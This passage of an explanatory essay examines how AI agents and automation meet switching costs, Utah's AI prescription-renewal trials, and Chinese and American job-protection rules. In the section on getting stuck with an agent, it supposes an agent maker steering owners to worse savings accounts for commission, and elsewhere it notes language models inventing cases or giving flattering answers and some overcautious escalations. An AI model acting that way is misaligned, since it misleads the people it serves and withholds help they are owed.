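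Lawmakers could make automatic switching the norm. The UK government has consulted on testing opt-out switching, in which households would move to a cheaper deal unless they objected. This would reach people who never open their letters, but it would also give the scheme's designers considerable power over which suppliers those people ended up with.

### What AI agents might add

*The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, makes the general case for expecting more of this. One of its authors works at Amazon. The chapter builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that transaction costs, the costs of using a market, largely determine how firms and markets are organised. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies all take human time. Agents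 could do much of this work for very little money, so people would use markets in cases where it is now too much bother.

A saver with $1,000 in an account paying 1% might earn $30 more in a year by moving it, but if the move takes $180 worth of effort, it is sensible to leave the money where it is. If the effort cost only $5, the move would be worth making, and the saver could repeat it whenever rates changed.

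People have moved large amounts of deposits without AI agents. McKinsey cites Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund that held $268 billion of its users' spare cash by 2017, and Raisin, a mainly European marketplace that has placed over $80 billion in savings accounts at more than 250 banks. McKinsey forecasts that if 10 to 20% of European consumers let agents move their spare cash, banks' interest margins could fall by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The adoption figure is an assumption, and the consultancy wrote the forecast for banks that might buy its advice.

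Some of the necessary products exist. Meow, a financial technology company, lets AI agents open business bank accounts, issue cards and send payments, according to EMARKETER's *AI agents could make opening—and switching—bank accounts easier*. Its customers are all businesses, which can set spending limits and name the people who must approve a transaction. The same article reports a survey in which 10.1% of American bank customers said they would consider switching if it weren't so difficult. That seemingly low share may understate how many would switch, because people are poor judges of what they would do if a task became easy. Ofgem's customers, for example, had shown no interest in switching for years before they received the letters.

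### When other people have to move too

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) distinguish switching costs that software can remove from those that depend on other people. Moving data, updating regular payments, changing settings and telling everyone the new details is tedious, but someone can check whether it worked. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to take over these tasks and drive their cost towards zero. An agent can also move its owner's contact list to a new network, but the owner will be alone there unless the contacts move too.

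Farrell and Klemperer described something similar as "collective switching costs", which build up when each person's choice depends on the choices others have made. A thousand people might all prefer a new messaging app but stay on the old one because each is waiting for the rest to move.

Savings accounts and energy contracts are mostly easy to switch. An employer needs a worker's new account number but doesn't have to change banks, and a new energy supplier uses the same wires as the old one. A joint account is slightly harder to move because the other holder has to agree. A company's payroll system is harder still. Software can copy the records, but Catalini and colleagues point out that the company also relies on the old provider to file its taxes correctly and take responsibility for mistakes.

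Agents can reduce some collective switching costs without anyone having to switch. An agent could collect messages from three networks and post its owner's replies to each, so the owner could join a new network without leaving the old ones. This might make new networks much easier to start. It doesn't help someone who wants to leave a network because they object to how it treats people, since their messages would still be on it.

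Catalini and colleagues offer a theory but don't measure how much switching costs have fallen. The distinction between the two kinds of cost seems sound, but "towards zero" may be too strong for paperwork where mistakes are expensive. If an agent misses one mortgage payment while switching banks, its owner may spend more than $180 worth of time sorting it out.

### Does the customer gain the choice, or the agent?

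The hopeful interpretation is that customers gain influence, because a supplier that treats them badly can lose them at any moment. Another is that customers never really chose their supplier and still don't, and whoever controls the agent now decides where they go.

Ofgem's trials give some support to both. In the second and third trials, about 70% of the people who switched took the exclusive tariff named in their letters, even though Energyhelpline's advisers and website offered them others and they could usually have found a cheaper one. Whoever ran the auction therefore had a lot of influence over which tariff they chose.

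But when the exclusive tariff came from a small or medium supplier, only 26% of switchers took it. Survey evidence suggests that these customers distrust less familiar brands, and they were free to choose a different tariff. Ofgem also required suppliers to have a customer-service rating of at least 2.5 stars to bid in its auctions. An individual customer could not have imposed that condition, so in this respect collective switching gave customers more influence over suppliers.

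The same distrust of unknown names had less effect when switching was automatic. loveMONEY's *Energy bills* (2021) is a first-person account of letting switching services choose a series of suppliers. The first switch saved about £90. The second was to Tonik, which went bust within months, and a later one was to Green, which also went bust. The writer had heard of neither company and would have rejected both on a comparison website, but for some reason didn't mind when a service suggested them. This is one person's experience, and the writer could have refused each switch and accepts the blame for not doing so.

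The writer still had influence, in the sense that a different judgement would have changed the result, but did not use it. Not having to was much of the service's appeal. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents partly because they save a lot of effort, even when the decisions are no better or are worse. That can be a sensible trade for one household, but if millions make it, suppliers have the same reason as web shops to suit the agents.

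An agent that compares only prices will switch a customer's supplier to save £60, but not because the customer spent an hour on hold to the helpline. A supplier could therefore close its helpline without losing the customers who rely on such agents. Although switching would be easier than ever, these customers' annoyance would have less effect on the company unless they told the agent about it.

Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents will do best where people's preferences are simple. Savings accounts are a good candidate, since most people want a high rate, deposit insurance and access to their money. Choosing an energy supplier is a little more complicated because its service and finances also matter, as Tonik's customers found. An agent could ask its owner about these preferences once and apply the answers every time. A clear instruction such as "Never move me to a company with bad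 reviews to save less than £100" would give the owner more influence over suppliers than most people have now.

### How suppliers can respond

Suppliers can make leaving harder again in many ways. They can raise exit fees, or offer rewards that customers lose when they leave, as airlines do with frequent-flyer points. They can also make products incompatible on purpose. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly changed its razors so that other companies' blades wouldn't fit. A bank might do the same with an app that no agent can operate.

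Some companies will try to keep agents out through their terms of service or limits on how many pages a visitor can load, much as Amazon did with Perplexity's Assistant. Catalini and colleagues think such limits are hard to enforce because an agent can scroll, click and pause like a person. They expect companies to demand proof that a human is present instead. Banks already have legal reasons to check customers' identities, so they could demand this proof without appearing to obstruct anyone. Their fraud systems may also obstruct agents by accident. McKinsey warns that frequent transfers between several accounts can look like money laundering.

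A supplier could also offer good terms only to customers who have agents. Klemperer observes that the pattern of offering bargains and later overcharging is clearest when a firm can tell new customers from captive ones. A bank that could identify agent users might pay them 4% and everyone else 1%. People without agents would gain nothing from the extra competition, and they would probably include many of the older customers Ofgem reached by post and phone.

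Other responses would leave customers better off. McKinsey advises banks to share some of the extra interest with customers and to offer accounts designed for automatic transfers. Paying customers more to keep them is consistent with the hopeful reading.

### Getting stuck with an agent

Customers can also find it hard to switch agents. After a year, an agent may have a record of the suppliers a customer dislikes, permission to use several accounts and a long history of corrections. The customer would have to build all of this up again with another agent, which fits Klemperer's definition of a switching cost. Catalini and colleagues expect customer history that can't be exported to remain one of the few durable ways to keep customers.

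The two-period model also applies here. Companies have a reason to offer agents cheaply now and profit from them later, by raising the fee or taking commission to send customers to worse deals. Suppose an agent's owner would give up $60 to avoid the effort of replacing it. The agent's maker could steer the owner's $6,000 in savings to an account paying up to 1 percentage point below the best rate before a year's lost interest made it worth changing agents.

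The owner would also have to notice the problem. A rise in the agent's fee is easy to spot, but to find out that the agent chose the fourth-best account, the owner would have to search the market, which is the work they wanted to avoid. A second agent from a different company could check the first one's choices now and then, but that would help only if the second agent had no similar commission deals.

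British energy customers don't seem to have been badly locked in to their switching services, probably because the services held little information about them beyond their energy use and address. When Look After My Bills took over Weflip's customers, the loveMONEY writer disliked the new service and joined another. An assistant that also handles someone's email, shopping and bank accounts would be much harder to leave.

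Companies could make it easier to change agents by letting owners export their preferences and past instructions in a form other agents can read. Lawmakers could require this, and could also make agents disclose the commission on each recommendation. Neither measure would ensure that owners read the recommendations, but dissatisfied owners could change agents without starting again.

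## Occupational licensing: Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Unlike a saver leaving a bank, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets needs approval from someone with a licence to get more. American law has reserved this approval for people for over a century. In January 2026, Utah began letting software handle most of the renewal process in a trial with Doctronic, a New York company.

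### What a licence does

An occupational licence is legal permission to do a job. Nobody may prescribe drugs without one, however skilled they are. A certificate is less strict. One in bookkeeping shows that its holder has the skill, but people without it may still keep books. In recent surveys by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a little over a fifth of employed Americans said they held a licence, including doctors, nurses, teachers, electricians and hairdressers.

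Licensing laws usually let a public board control who enters an occupation. The board sets the training and exams, and can revoke the licence of anyone who does the job badly. These laws mostly exclude software implicitly, because a chatbot can't attend medical school and has no livelihood to lose.

Defenders of licensing say it protects the public. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, traces American medical licensing to the late nineteenth century, when patients faced a chaotic market of badly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In 1910 a survey of medical schools, the Flexner Report, showed how much their teaching varied, and common standards followed.

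Critics see licensing as a way for people already in an occupation to protect their incomes. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that organised medicine used licensing to limit the number of doctors and raise their earnings. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, thinks resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

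Both accounts can be true of the same rule. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises an article by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy. The check-up may reveal a new illness, and the practice can charge for it. But doctors also complain that renewals take up so much time. Many would probably be glad to hand over the paperwork if they could keep the appointment.

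### How Utah set the rule aside

In 2024 Utah's legislature passed SB 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and required it to run a regulatory sandbox. A company that wants a rule lifted submits a plan for using its product safely. The office vets the plan, consults the agency that enforces the rule, and signs an agreement listing which rules the state won't enforce and for how long. The company then sends in data, and the office reports what it learns to the legislature. ElizaChat and Dentacor have also made such agreements, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*.

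Zach Boyd, the office's director, explained in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that a product can qualify even if current law forbids it. The applicant argues that legislators probably would not have meant to block that kind of technology. The legislature voted for the sandbox, but officials decided it should cover prescriptions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's software authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents for twelve months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Although it is titled a draft, Boyd signed it in October 2025, as did the state's head of professional licensing and Doctronic's chief executive.

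The licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company kept to its plan. It also waived some rules for remote medical care. Federal law still applied, and patients kept their right to sue.

The division also promises not to discipline a doctor employed by Doctronic whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. The name on a prescription normally shows that someone has judged the drug right for the patient, but under this clause it can be the name of a doctor who has never read the case.

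### From an empty bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient runs out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The patient submits a selfie and photo ID on Doctronic's website, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Under the company's plan, the patient also photographs the old bottle or its label, and the software reads the drug and dose from the picture. It then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent, such as a change of dose.

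Next, a chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit medical guidelines, the software recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. If something looks wrong, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from AI.

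About 190 drugs are eligible, including statins, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptive pills. The list excludes controlled substances (such as opioids), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The laboratory monitoring rule seems to exclude fewer drugs than its wording suggests, because metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, are both eligible, yet the memo gives kidney and thyroid tests as examples of information that could improve a renewal decision.

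Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal at launch, on top of the price of the drug. The company's page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says that Doctronic has since stopped charging the fee and that the programme carries malpractice insurance. But a state review found that Doctronic's general terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May 2026 the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

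### When a doctor looks at the case

In phase one of Utah's trial, a doctor licensed in the state reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The trial may eventually allow renewals without a doctor, but some early reports gave the impression that it did so from the start. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement", and Medical Economics wrote that the software could approve some without a doctor signing off.

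The agreement sets phase one at 250 patients. In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. In phase three, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10% after the renewals are sent. Escalated cases go to a doctor in every phase. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that doctors check only 10% of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three. But the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) still describes phase two as a review of prescriptions soon after they go out.

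The timing of the review matters as much as the number of cases. A doctor who reviews a renewal before it is issued can refuse it. If the doctor finds the problem a week later, they can still phone the patient and stop further supplies, but the patient may already have taken a week's worth of tablets.

Progress has been slower than the company hoped. In January its founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. In July they expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But in October doctors still had to approve every renewal, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo. After about nine months, the trial was still in a phase designed for 250 patients. Either few people had used it, or the state had kept requiring doctors' approval longer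 than the agreement did. The trial's original twelve months also ended that October, so it needed its extension to continue.

### What happens to 1,000 requests

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and the other 31% were overcautious.

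Out of 1,000 requests, then, the software would recommend renewing 720. Doctors would agree at once with about 655 of these and question about 65. The software would escalate the other 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily in the doctors' view. If those rates stayed the same, the doctors' part in every 1,000 requests would change as follows:

| Stage of the trial | Cases a doctor sees before the pharmacy gets the renewal | Cases a doctor sees at any time |
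|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Phase two | 280 | 1,000 |
| Phase three, with a 5% sample | 280 | 316 |
| Phase three, with a 10% sample | 280 | 352 |

With a 10% sample, doctors would see 352 cases instead of 1,000, and no licensed prescriber would review the other 648. The licensing rule was clearly preventing a good deal of automation. It also gave doctors some influence, since they wanted to know more about 65 of the 720 patients before agreeing. With 10% sampling, about 58 of those 65 renewals would go through without a doctor seeing them, and doctors would discover the other seven or so too late to stop the first supply.

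Doctors could end up seeing even fewer cases. Adam Oskowitz, the doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the software to approve more. If it also approved only the 87 cases that doctors thought it had escalated unnecessarily, they would see about 274 in every 1,000. But the state wrote alongside the results that it welcomes overcaution in a new system.

### What the doctors' agreement can show

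The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They evidently didn't approve everything, but their employer had a strong interest in the result, and the sample was small.

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate for 97% of the 720 recommendations, or about 698. This implies that the second doctor agreed with the software in roughly 43 of the 65 disputed cases, so many of the first doctors' doubts may have been matters on which reasonable doctors differ.

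But the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor might have doubted some of the 655 renewals that the first had accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. To test that properly, second doctors would need to review a random sample of all the cases.

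A more serious limitation is that the doctors were judging information gathered by the chatbot. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might have noticed black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. If the chatbot doesn't ask about them and the patient doesn't mention them, the reviewing doctor can't know. The doctor and the software would then agree on a dangerous renewal, and their agreement would count as a success in the results.

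The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argues that agreement rates alone cannot show that the software is safe to use independently. It wants independent studies of whether the software misses important problems, makes medication errors or treats some groups of patients worse than others. It also warns that doctors may trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which would make even a full review less useful.

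Before the launch, Utah had even less evidence about renewals. A state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The figure appears to come from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time and the leading diagnosis 81% of the time. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed over the months a patient has been taking a drug.

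In March 2026 Mello criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state has since published the five-month results and begun a third-party evaluation. Another outside group tested whether people could deliberately make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. About three months into the trial, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either.

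### How carefully people renew prescriptions

In its May memo, the state argued that ordinary renewals often get much less attention than they would from a doctor who knows the patient and studies every blood test. Comparing the software with such a doctor would therefore be unfair. Licensing ensures that a qualified person could review a renewal closely, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

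The state admitted that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist can see the customer and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The state also conceded that missing records matter most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's software handles.

Critics wanted the software to have access to patients' full medical records. The state considered requiring either those records or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, but decided this would exclude too many people. By one estimate in the memo, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The state recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and ask those who decline both why.

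Keeping the doctor in place also has drawbacks. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting prescriptions. That would be around 37,500 deaths, but Pavelle's figure also includes people who can't afford the drugs, whom faster renewals won't help. The trial hasn't yet shown how many people take their medicine more reliably because of it.

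### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the state on regulating doctors, but it had no part in approving the trial. Its chair, Alan Smith, said that members learned of the programme from the news. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter that called for the trial's immediate suspension and objected that the state had not consulted them before the launch. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires someone to reassess the patient, consider the dose, and check for side effects and interactions with other drugs. It warned that without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

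Smith later gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months, so an earlier prescription doesn't prove that the drug is still suitable. Smith and the other signatories belong to professions that the licensing rules protect, but that doesn't weaken this argument.

The state replied the next day that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that it included many of their suggestions. It reminded the members that their board was only advisory, and it declined to suspend the trial because a doctor was already checking every renewal. That justification was reasonable in phase one, but it won't apply in phase two, when patients can collect their drugs before a doctor has looked at the case.

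Even so, the letter seems to have had some effect. In its May memo, the state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current lab results on file. The state's slides for the board list one drug removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. Boyd's office also set up a joint working group with the board.

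The trial never depended on the board's cooperation, so the board had none to withdraw. It could only complain and hope that officials would listen, and some did.

### The FDA and a licence for software

In the US, states license the people who practise medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices, including some software. Utah and Doctronic treat renewals as medical practice, which would put them under state control. Bressman, who teaches medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the software meets the FDA's definition of a device. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article with much the same conclusion.

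The FDA has not settled the question. It had made no public comment on the trial when Bressman wrote in April 2026. In July a spokesperson said it had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the agency's approach as hands-off. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe drugs with a state's approval, which suggests to Bressman that current law is at best unclear.

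Bressman proposes licensing medical AI roughly as states license doctors. A central authority would define what the software must be able to do, test it before use and keep monitoring it afterwards. Passing a medical exam wouldn't be enough, because a model that does well on exam questions can still give made-up, flattering or inconsistent answers in practice. Bressman would have wanted Utah to require data on renewals before the launch.

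Mello's proposals are less sweeping. She calls for strong oversight, public reporting and clear rules about who is accountable when the software harms someone. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes or extends a product after regulators accept it, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original. Doctronic already hopes to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss, and to write some new prescriptions, such as those for antibiotics.

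Licensing software would fit the view that licensing exists to protect the public, provided the tests were good. Doctors would lose their influence over individual cases, because a fully licensed system would no longer need a doctor. People would decide what standards the software had to meet and when to withdraw it, but patients would deal mainly with the software. Utah officials have proposed a version of this to the medical board, with an FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state supervision. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute.

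### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has gone ahead without a national system. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a trial there in which software writes patients' initial prescriptions for acne treatments, instead of renewing what a doctor has already chosen. The patient scans their face with an app, which grades the acne and picks from eight topical treatments, such as creams and gels.

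A doctor reviews Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the doctor reviews them weekly, after the software has sent them. After that, the doctor checks at least 10% each month. Doctronic's agreement requires advance review for 250 patients, 150 more than Nolla's. Acne creams are much safer than blood thinners, which may justify the difference. Nolla's chief executive says that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it.

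The medical board had more say this time. Nolla met its members before the state approved the trial, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

### An AI law firm in England and a ban in Illinois

Regulators can also allow AI without suspending their rules. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales authorised Garfield AI as a law firm. Garfield's software helps people and small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder letter to the small claims court. The client must approve each step before the software takes it, and it may not propose case law because language models sometimes invent cases.

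Garfield needed ordinary authorisation, and named solicitors remain responsible for what the firm does. These licensed solicitors therefore have a strong reason to care about the software's mistakes, although this doesn't guarantee that a solicitor reads every letter. Clients have more direct influence through their approval. A plumber owed £900 may know nothing about court procedure but can still decide not to sue a good customer.

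Illinois, by contrast, barred AI in August 2025 from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for some other support tasks under their supervision. If AI drafts a treatment plan, a therapist must review and approve it.

The Illinois law keeps a therapist in charge of treatment, so a patient for whom it isn't working can tell a person with the authority to change it. A company that showed its software gets good results would still have to persuade the legislature to change the law before it could remove the therapist. But the ban applies to services offered as therapy, so the many people who can't afford a therapist or face a long wait for one can still describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot.

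## Employment contracts: Chinese dismissal rulings and the American dockworkers' agreement

Most employed Americans hold no occupational licence, so no licensing board will object if their employer gives their work to software. Any protection they have comes from their contracts and dismissal law. Most American employers can dismiss workers for almost any reason, while Chinese employers need a legally recognised ground. A union can also bargain for protections the law doesn't provide, as dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts did in 2025.

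### How a firing cost delays software

Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and software that does the same job costs $20,000. Replacing the worker saves $40,000 a year. If dismissal is free, the employer gains from the first day, but if severance, notice and legal risk add up to $60,000, the employer takes 18 months to break even.

Cheaper software shortens the delay, but even free software would take 12 months to pay back the firing cost, because the employer can't save more than the worker's $60,000 a year. At $5,000 a year, the software would take about 13 months.

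A firing cost discourages hasty replacement of workers more than replacement in general. An employer who is sure the software will work for ten years will probably pay the $60,000 and dismiss the worker now, but one who has doubts may wait, since recruiting and training someone new would be expensive if the software failed.

### A map-data collector in Beijing

A man surnamed Liu joined a Beijing technology company on 1 July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched entirely to AI-led automated collection and closed Liu's department. It dismissed him that December. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the city's human resources bureau publicised his case a year later as a model for others.

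The company relied on Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The employer must give either 30 days' written notice or a month's pay, plus severance, according to CBL Translations' *AI Layoff Compliance Explained*.

The dispute was over whether AI counts as such a change. Guidance that Beijing's high court and arbitration commission issued in 2024 sets a strict test. The two sides must have been unable to foresee the change when they signed, and the change must make the main terms impossible to carry out, or so expensive that doing so would be plainly unfair. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025), a Chinese news report on the case, gives the examples of natural disasters and of moves and shutdowns that new laws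 or policies force on a company.

The arbitration panel decided that adopting AI was the company's own decision, and that dismissing Liu shifted an ordinary business risk onto him. The company sued and lost, then lost its appeal. The appeal judges held that a company should expect markets and technology to change, according to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision, not Force Majeure* (2026). The company had also failed to show that it consulted Liu about changing his contract.

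The panel's point about foresight is open to question. Hardly anyone in 2009 could have predicted how AI would collect map data in 2024, and if knowing that technology changes is enough, almost no invention will ever pass the test. The panel's other reason, that the company switched voluntarily and chose when to do so, is easier to defend.

Liu had asked for double the normal severance, which is the penalty for unlawful dismissal, and the panel ruled in his favour. Chinese law generally sets severance at a month's pay for each year of service, so the doubled sum was probably about 31 months' pay. If software cost a third of his wage, as in the earlier example, the employer would need nearly four years to recover that sum. For someone with two years' service, the penalty would be four months' pay, which the employer would recover in six months.

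### A supervisor of chatbot answers in Hangzhou

The worker in the Hangzhou case, surnamed Zhou, checked an AI model's answers to users and filtered out illegal material and breaches of privacy. He earned 25,000 yuan a month, about $3,640. In early 2025 his employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, the company dismissed him.

The company blamed restructuring and reduced staffing needs, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI could do his job.

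Zhou won at arbitration. The company then took the dispute to a district court and on to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published its ruling against the company in April 2026. The judges applied much the same test as in Beijing. They held that a "major change" typically means something like a merger or a relocation, and that the company hadn't shown the contract was impossible to perform. They also found that another job at 40% less pay was not a reasonable offer.

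The court ordered the company to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, probably on top of the 311,695 yuan it had offered when it dismissed him. The award alone would be less than that offer, but the two sums together are close to the 575,000 yuan he would get as double severance for eleven and a half years of service. Reports disagree on how long he worked there. Mint's *China Wants Its Companies to Embrace AI—Without Firing Workers* puts it at more than a decade. The Hangzhou government's account has him joining in November 2022, which would make double severance only about 125,000 yuan.

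If that is right, dismissing Zhou unlawfully cost the company roughly 10 months of his pay more than it had expected. If software costs a third of his wage, the extra cost would delay payback by about 16 months.

### What Chinese employers can still do

A court in Guangzhou had already ruled in 2024 for a graphic designer whose work AI image programs had replaced. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) counts three such rulings that the Chinese government has publicised. Officials made the Hangzhou ruling a model case, which guides Chinese judges but does not bind them. CBL Translations notes that courts have wide discretion over what counts as a change in circumstances.

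Taylor Wessing points out that employers can also end a contract by mutual agreement, which usually means offering the worker enough money to leave. Article 41 of the same law also allows collective redundancies and lists "major technological innovation" as one of the grounds. A company might therefore have a better legal case for dismissing thirty people because of AI than for dismissing one.

Large layoffs carry political risk, though, and employers in China have long needed regulators' approval for them. In late 2025 the labour ministry told companies not to dismiss people as they adopted AI, and regulators now sometimes ask for proof that AI is not the reason for a layoff, according to Mint's unnamed sources. This pressure may well protect more jobs than the courts do, but officials can withdraw it without changing any law.

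In October 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines with 18 tasks for limiting AI's effect on jobs. They favour AI in dangerous work and where workers are scarce, and call for caution in industries that employ many people, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). They also encourage companies to set up an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn staff before a large AI project and help them retrain or find other work, according to Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026). A warning would have helped Zhou, who found out about the AI after losing his job, but the guidelines let companies decide whether to give one.

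### What the dockworkers' contract bans and allows

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In October 2024, 45,000 of them went on strike for three days. They returned to work after port employers agreed to a 62% pay rise over six years, but the truce depended on settling a dispute about automation by 15 January, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). The two sides reached a deal a week before the deadline. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved it, by the union's count (ILA (2025)).

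The resulting contract, USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, runs until 30 September 2030. USMX, the United States Maritime Alliance, represents the employers. Its rules on technology differ according to the machine:

| Technology | Rule until 30 September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
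| New gantry cranes that stack containers in the yard | Allowed, including by remote control, if a union operator controls the movement of cargo to and from ships and trucks |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Allowed with their present staffing |
| Other new technology | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing, or after a set procedure that can end in arbitration |
| Minor changes that affect no jobs or hours | Allowed without that procedure if both sides' chairs agree |

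The contract defines "fully automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal where one person supervised fifty machines might not qualify. The rule for yard cranes is much stricter because it specifies what the person must control.

Before buying new technology, an employer must tell the union in writing how it expects the technology to affect safety and productivity, what staffing the technology needs and any new work it creates. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they can't, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days, and the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator has 30 days after the hearings to decide. The union can delay a machine for about seven months, plus the hearings, and bargain over who will work with it, but it can't outright veto technology that the contract doesn't ban.

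The dockworkers' contract includes a general promise to protect the workforce in its article on technology, but the only number it sets there is a minimum of one operator per new yard crane while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When the terminal is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number. These terms are less generous than accounts of the deal suggested. Fortune's source said that ports would have to hire when they added technology, and Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* also reported guaranteed jobs wherever ports automate partially.

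If four such cranes replaced ten vehicles that each had a driver, four operators would satisfy the minimum, and the union would have to bargain for the other six jobs. Requiring one person per crane is still a constraint. Labor Notes contrasts it with a container terminal in Long Beach, California, where trucks and cranes run without operators.

The union can ask for an outside audit of any technology that has gone through the procedure. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the port's workers. If the terminal refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour, which is one of the few exceptions to its promise not to strike before 2030.

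### Losing half the jobs without dismissing anyone

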